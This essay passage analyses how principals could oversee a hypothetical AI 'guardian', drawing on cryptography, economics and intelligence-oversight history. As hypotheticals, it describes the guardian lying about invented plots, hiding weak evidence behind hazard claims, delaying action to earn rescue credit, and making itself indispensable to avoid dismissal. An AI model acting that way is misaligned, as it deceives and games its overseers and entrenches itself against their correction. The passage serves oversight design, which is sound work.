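Neither result endangers any system in use. HAWK is only a candidate, and its larger versions remain impractical to attack. The AES attack doesn't work on the full cipher, and even for seven rounds it assumes that the attacker can obtain $2^{105}$ encrypted messages of his choice, which is impossible in practice. Anthropic also reports small improvements, of less than a factor of ten, in attacks on several other algorithms, including Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs.

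The effort needed to check results matters just as much for a guardian. The model took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers who weren't cryptographers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key. But Anthropic wanted to verify and publish these discoveries. A guardian that had found a way to forge signatures could choose not to report it, and its principals can't run a test to show that no such attack exists.

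Using two unrelated hash functions for each commitment would help, because the guardian could swap a file only by finding a substitute that matched both. Principals could also reseal old files with newer functions before the old ones became doubtful. Secrets that must last are safer if the guardian uses Shamir's method to divide the file itself, instead of encrypting the file and dividing the key. Four shares then reveal nothing about the file's contents, however much computing power someone has, because they are consistent with every possible file of that length.

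The other steps need backups that don't depend on cryptography:

| What the scheme relies on | What a guardian could do if it broke it | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor signatures | Forge readings | Frozen samples and paper logs |
| Commitments | Replace a sealed file | Shares that custodians received before the action |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Prove a false prediction | The panel reruns the models on opened files |
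| Encrypted delivery of shares | Read or alter them on the way | Couriers |

These backups are slower, and they again rely on people whom the guardian might deceive or persuade. A courier can't deliver nine shares in the second before the guardian locks a laboratory, so in an emergency the shares would have to travel electronically and the custodians would have to confirm them in person later. Principals would need the backups in place from the start, because they might never learn that the cryptography had failed.

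## Whether verified reports would give principals power over a guardian

Suppose the six-step scheme works. A panel opens the guardian's pandemic file and finds that there was never a plot. The principals then know that the guardian lied, but they may not be able to do anything about it.

The US Senate's intelligence committee was in a similar position in December 2014, when it released a summary of its report on the CIA's brutal interrogations after September 2001. Kibbe (2014), in *The Senate's torture report shows how hamstrung Congressional oversight of the intelligence community really is*, found it full of examples of the agency misdescribing its programmes and counted 263 uses of the word "inaccurate". *CIA Torture Report*, a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists, noted that this oversight had not yet brought any remedies. The government had deflected several earlier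 attempts to obtain remedies by invoking the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep sensitive evidence out of court. The CIA's director declined to say whether a future president might order such interrogations again, according to Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (2014).

### What a lie has to cost

Assume that the guardian weighs gains against losses. (If its builders had managed to make it honest whatever the consequences, nobody would need to deter it.) Let $g$ be what it gains from a lie, such as more authority or computing power. Let $q$ be the chance that the principals detect the lie, and $L$ what the guardian loses if they punish it. Lying doesn't pay if

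$$qL > g.$$

A panel that opens 20 of 200 reports has a 10% chance of finding a single false one, so the penalty must exceed ten times the gain. If the panel opens 50 reports, the penalty must exceed four times the gain.

Principals may not be able to credibly threaten a guardian with dismissal, the obvious penalty for inventing a rescue. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 5% without the guardian and 2.5% with it, and a replacement would take four years to build. Dismissing the guardian would raise the chance of a catastrophe in those four years from 9.6% to 18.5%. Few principals would accept that increase to punish one invented rescue, and the guardian would know this.

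The condition therefore needs another term, the chance $s$ that the principals would carry out the penalty:

$$qsL > g.$$

Suppose the guardian would lose 100 times as much from being dismissed as it gains from a lie, but there is only a 2% chance that the principals would dismiss it after detecting the lie. If they detect 10% of lies, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.02 × 100, or 0.2 times the gain, so the guardian does better by lying. A milder penalty may work better. The guardian might lose only 20 times the gain if the principals took away its control of laboratory locks, but if they would do this nine times out of ten after detecting a lie, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 × 20, or 1.8 times the gain.

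Lying may make punishment less likely. A guardian that invents a pandemic plot makes the world look more dangerous, so dismissing the guardian looks more reckless. If the lie reduced the chance of dismissal from 2% to 0.5%, the threat of dismissal wouldn't deter the guardian even if the panel caught every lie.

Businesses often stay honest without an outside enforcer, and Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, examined how reputation can take the enforcer's place. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, summarises their model as one in which sellers keep quality high because they expect to profit from future sales. That works because disappointed customers can go elsewhere, which the principals of a single guardian can't do. The principals could run two rival guardians, but would then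 have to make sure the two didn't cooperate against them.

If the principals are voters, they must also believe the panel. Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo built a game-theoretic model of why warnings from oversight bodies often change nothing. They found that people may doubt the motives behind criticism from a contested overseer, according to the University of Chicago's *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable*. A guardian could cast doubt on the panel's motives, which might be easier than deceiving the panel.

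Detecting a guardian's lie is useful even if nobody can punish the guardian, because engineers may be able to find and correct the fault that caused it. But they would need a way to tell whether the guardian had stopped lying or had learned to lie more carefully.

### When silence is bad news

Principals may also be able to learn from what the guardian doesn't report. In 1981, the economists Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) worked out when this is possible. In one of Milgrom's models, a salesman can show buyers information about his product or withhold it, and buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable.

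To apply this reasoning to a guardian, suppose each of its rescue claims has a score from 0 to 100 for how strongly the evidence supports it, and the scores are evenly spread. If the guardian published no evidence, its principals would assume the average score, 50, for every claim. It would therefore do better to publish the evidence for every claim above 50. The principals would then assume an average of 25 for the remaining claims, so the guardian would publish the evidence for those above 25 too. This would continue until only claims scoring 0 remain unpublished.

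The argument assumes that any evidence the guardian publishes is genuine, that publishing it is harmless, and that the audience knows it exists. In business an audit can ensure that the evidence is genuine, as Smith notes in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Here the reporting scheme would have to do so.

Without that last assumption, silence is harder to interpret. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, explains the idea with sellers who sometimes have no information but can't prove it. Buyers can't assume that every silent seller is hiding something, so a seller with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no information.

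A guardian can similarly hide weak evidence by claiming that it is too dangerous to publish, if the claim is plausible. Suppose a guardian makes 100 claims of success, with the strength of their evidence spread evenly from 0 to 100. The evidence for 25 of them really is too dangerous to publish, but the principals can't tell which ones. If the danger is unrelated to the strength of the evidence, those 25 have an average score of 50. The guardian also withholds the evidence for the 25 harmless claims that score below 33, which average about 17. The principals see 50 claims without evidence and correctly estimate their average score at 33. The guardian therefore benefits from withholding the evidence for a harmless claim that scores 20, because publishing it would lower the principals' estimate of that claim from 33 to 20.

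In general, let $h$ be the share of claims that are truly hazardous and $t$ the score below which the guardian hides harmless evidence, with scores now running from 0 to 1. The guardian stops hiding evidence at the point where a claim's score equals the average score of all the secret claims:

$$\frac{h \times \frac{1}{2} + (1-h)\,t \times \frac{t}{2}}{h + (1-h)\,t} = t, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad t = \frac{\sqrt{h}}{1+\sqrt{h}}.$$

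| Claims truly too hazardous to publish | Harmless evidence hidden if the score (out of 100) is below | All claims kept secret | Share of the secret claims that could safely be public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | – |
| 1% | 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 17 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 33 | 50% | 50% |
| 49% | 41 | 70% | 30% |

A few real hazards can therefore hide a lot of needless secrecy. If one claim in a hundred is dangerous, the guardian keeps ten secret. The model probably undervalues the secret claims, because the best evidence of a pandemic plot may be the virus's genetic sequence, which is also the most dangerous thing in the file. If strong evidence tends to be hazardous, those claims are better on average than the table implies.

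The principals could have cleared experts examine each claim that publishing would be hazardous. If the experts reject a claim and the guardian still won't publish, the principals can again count its silence against it. But they can infer nothing from silence about an event they have never heard of. Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) opens with Donald Rumsfeld's remark about "unknown unknowns", the things people don't know that they don't know. Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* describes "black secrets", which officials will neither confirm nor deny because even admitting that they exist could do harm. With a numbered register of actions, the principals would at least know that there was something to ask about.

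### Rewarding rescues

If the principals reward verified rescues, the guardian has a reason to produce more of them, even if that doesn't make people safer. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this kind of problem in employment in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. A worker with several tasks will neglect those that are hard to measure if his pay depends on the others. They used their model to explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even with good, objective measures of output.

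A guardian has two main tasks. Quiet prevention, such as securing laboratories and improving DNA screening, keeps plots from forming. Rescue finds and stops plots that have formed. Suppose the guardian has two units of effort to spend each year, and 12 plots would form without any prevention. One unit of prevention reduces that to six, and two units reduce it to four. One unit of rescue stops half of the plots that form, and two units stop two-thirds.

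| How the guardian spends its effort | Plots that form | Provable rescues | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units on rescue | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| One unit on each | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Two units on prevention | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Dividing effort equally between prevention and rescue is safest, but a guardian rewarded for each rescue would put all its effort into rescue. Prevention would earn it nothing, because a plot that nobody forms leaves no record. Even if all eight of its rescues were real and perfectly proven, one more attack would succeed each year than under an equal split.

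The principals could also penalise successful attacks. If the guardian gains one point for each rescue and loses $k$ points for each successful attack, it earns $8 - 4k$ from all-out rescue and $3 - 3k$ from an equal split, so the equal split is better for it only if $k$ is more than 5. Such a penalty might work for frequent attacks, but for a catastrophe that would happen only once in decades anyway, it would depend almost entirely on luck.

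Rewarding proven rescues also gives the guardian a reason to act late. Suppose it could safely stop ten plots while the plotters were still only talking. It would have almost no proof that it had prevented anything, because most such talk leads nowhere. If it waited until the plotters had a weapon, it could prove that each plot was serious, but one of the ten would get through. It would then get credit for nine rescues instead of none, without having to manufacture a threat. A security agency judged on late-stage plots, the kind MI5 counts in its published totals, would face the same temptation.

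As a remedy modeled on the fixed wage, the principals could set the guardian's resources and authority in advance and not raise them when it proves a rescue. They could still use its reports to look for lies and mistakes. A fixed wage gives a lazy worker no reason to try harder, but this matters less for a guardian if its builders succeeded in making it want to prevent catastrophes.

### Can later disclosure restrain officials now?

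The political scientist Michael Colaresi argues in his 2014 book *Democracy Declassified* that officials may behave better if they expect people to read their secret files one day. *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (2018) summarises his argument as saying that institutions that review secrets afterwards let a democracy keep information hidden now by promising to reveal it later. Tobias Gibson's review for Good Authority gives two of the book's examples of presidents who suffered politically for abusing secrecy. Richard Nixon resigned over Watergate, and Ronald Reagan lost popularity and some of his ability to pass laws after the Iran-Contra affair.

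Colaresi also found statistical evidence that democracies with effective oversight were more likely to win international disputes than those without it. In *A Boom with Review* (Colaresi, 2012), he compared democracies by their freedom-of-information laws on national security, their legislatures' oversight powers and the freedom of their press. He used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates contestants' strength from who beat whom.

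This shows that oversight and success are correlated, but not that fear of later exposure is the reason. Helga Hernes, a former head of Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, writes in a review of the book that such committees rarely deal with foreign policy and mostly look at surveillance of the country's own citizens. If so, they can hardly discipline a government in a foreign crisis. Winning disputes is also an odd measure of honesty, since a government that misled its public might win too.

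In *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, Nedal and Schramm find that covert US attempts to change foreign governments fell sharply before the oversight reforms of 1973–75 and rose again under Reagan, when the reforms were already in place. They argue that sustained attention from Congress restrains presidents more reliably than formal rules do. This supports Colaresi's view that officials fear scrutiny, but it also means that a promise to open the files in thirty years is a weak restraint if nobody is likely to be interested by then.

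Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) is more sceptical, because lawmakers and judges lack the relevant information and can't judge how much harm a disclosure would do. The Claremont Review of Books quotes him on the executive's "stranglehold over the flow of national security information". His earlier article notes that most members of the Senate's intelligence committee learned from the press that President George W. Bush had authorised warrantless wiretapping. "What do I know?" Senator Wyden complained. "I'm only on the Intelligence Committee." A reviewer can sometimes do its job while depending on the secret-keeper, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did in its report on the NSA's phone records, but the board got the files it asked for.

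Sagar argues that waiting doesn't remove the dependence, because the executive also decides when a file is safe to release. Officials can destroy records before then, as some did in the Iran-Contra affair. A new government has less reason to protect the old one, but it may release only what suits it. In 2001, shortly before Reagan's papers were due to become public, George W. Bush issued an order that let a sitting president withhold the papers of earlier ones. Historians expected Reagan's papers to include Iran-Contra material involving Bush's father, Reagan's vice-president.

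Partisan motives can also help. MacDonald and McGrath (2016), in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, found that committees seem to re-examine the policies of a past opposition president once an ally takes office. This gives them a reason to read the old files, though partisanship may bias their reading.

The reporting scheme's hashes, custodians and fixed release dates resolve some of Sagar's objections, but they don't settle how dangerous the withheld parts of a file are. They also don't ensure that people learn of mistakes in time, which is why Gibson prefers Congress to vet secret actions when they happen. Sagar makes a similar point by citing Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought democracies learn from their mistakes but often too late. If a trusted guardian lets a pandemic through, finding out from the archives that the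 trust was a mistake won't help much.

### An agent with no career to lose

The public could take something away from Nixon and Reagan, but a guardian has no salary, family or historical reputation, so it isn't obvious what it would lose when its files were opened.

A guardian may still care about keeping its authority, if only because it needs authority to do its job. Delayed disclosure might then work better on a guardian than on an official, because a guardian may still be in office when the files open in thirty years, whereas an official of sixty can expect to be retired or dead. But the guardian will have had those thirty years to make itself indispensable. If it has become too important to dismiss by then, it has no reason to fear the release, however far ahead it plans. Principals who want to rely on later disclosure should therefore open some files within months, while they can still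 act on what they find.

A guardian's lack of a career may not matter so much, because the people and institutions around it can still be punished. A government could fine the company that designed it or withdraw the company's licence. It could dismiss operators who ignored warnings or officials who vouched for false reports. It could also reduce what the guardian is allowed to do, even if the guardian doesn't fear disgrace.

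Sanctions on people work only as far as those people can influence the guardian or detect its lies. A designer who faces ruin if the guardian misbehaves has a strong reason to test it thoroughly before release, but an equally strong reason to keep quiet if she discovers a lie afterwards. Harsher penalties for concealment may not solve this. Dye (2017) studied sellers who must pay damages if buyers find out that they withheld an estimate of an asset's value. Raising either the damages or the chance of getting caught made sellers disclose less often. One possible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. Nobody can compensate people for a pandemic, so the result may not carry over to guardians, but it is a reason to test such rules before relying on them. A safer rule might spare operators who report a lie promptly and punish only those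 who hide one.

Adding more overseers may not help either. Gibson warns that when several bodies share a burdensome task, each may leave it to the others. Nine custodians and two panels might all assume someone else had looked into the guardian's strange behaviour in May. Each should have a specific job, and the others should be able to see whether it has done that job.

Reducing the guardian's authority is the most direct sanction, and the principals could make it automatic by having each power expire unless a majority votes to renew it. They could then punish the guardian without a majority. But the principals would probably renew any power they couldn't do without. Even if a power did expire, little might change at first, as happened when Section 702 lapsed.

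To make the threat believable, the principals would have to keep other defences running, including human investigators and older software, even in years when the guardian seemed to do everything better. Suppose these defences could hold the yearly risk of catastrophe at 3%, instead of the 5% in the earlier example. Dismissing the guardian for four years would then raise the chance of a catastrophe from 9.6% to 11.5%, rather than to 18.5%. The principals might accept that increase to get rid of a guardian that had lied to them, and the guardian would have to allow for that.
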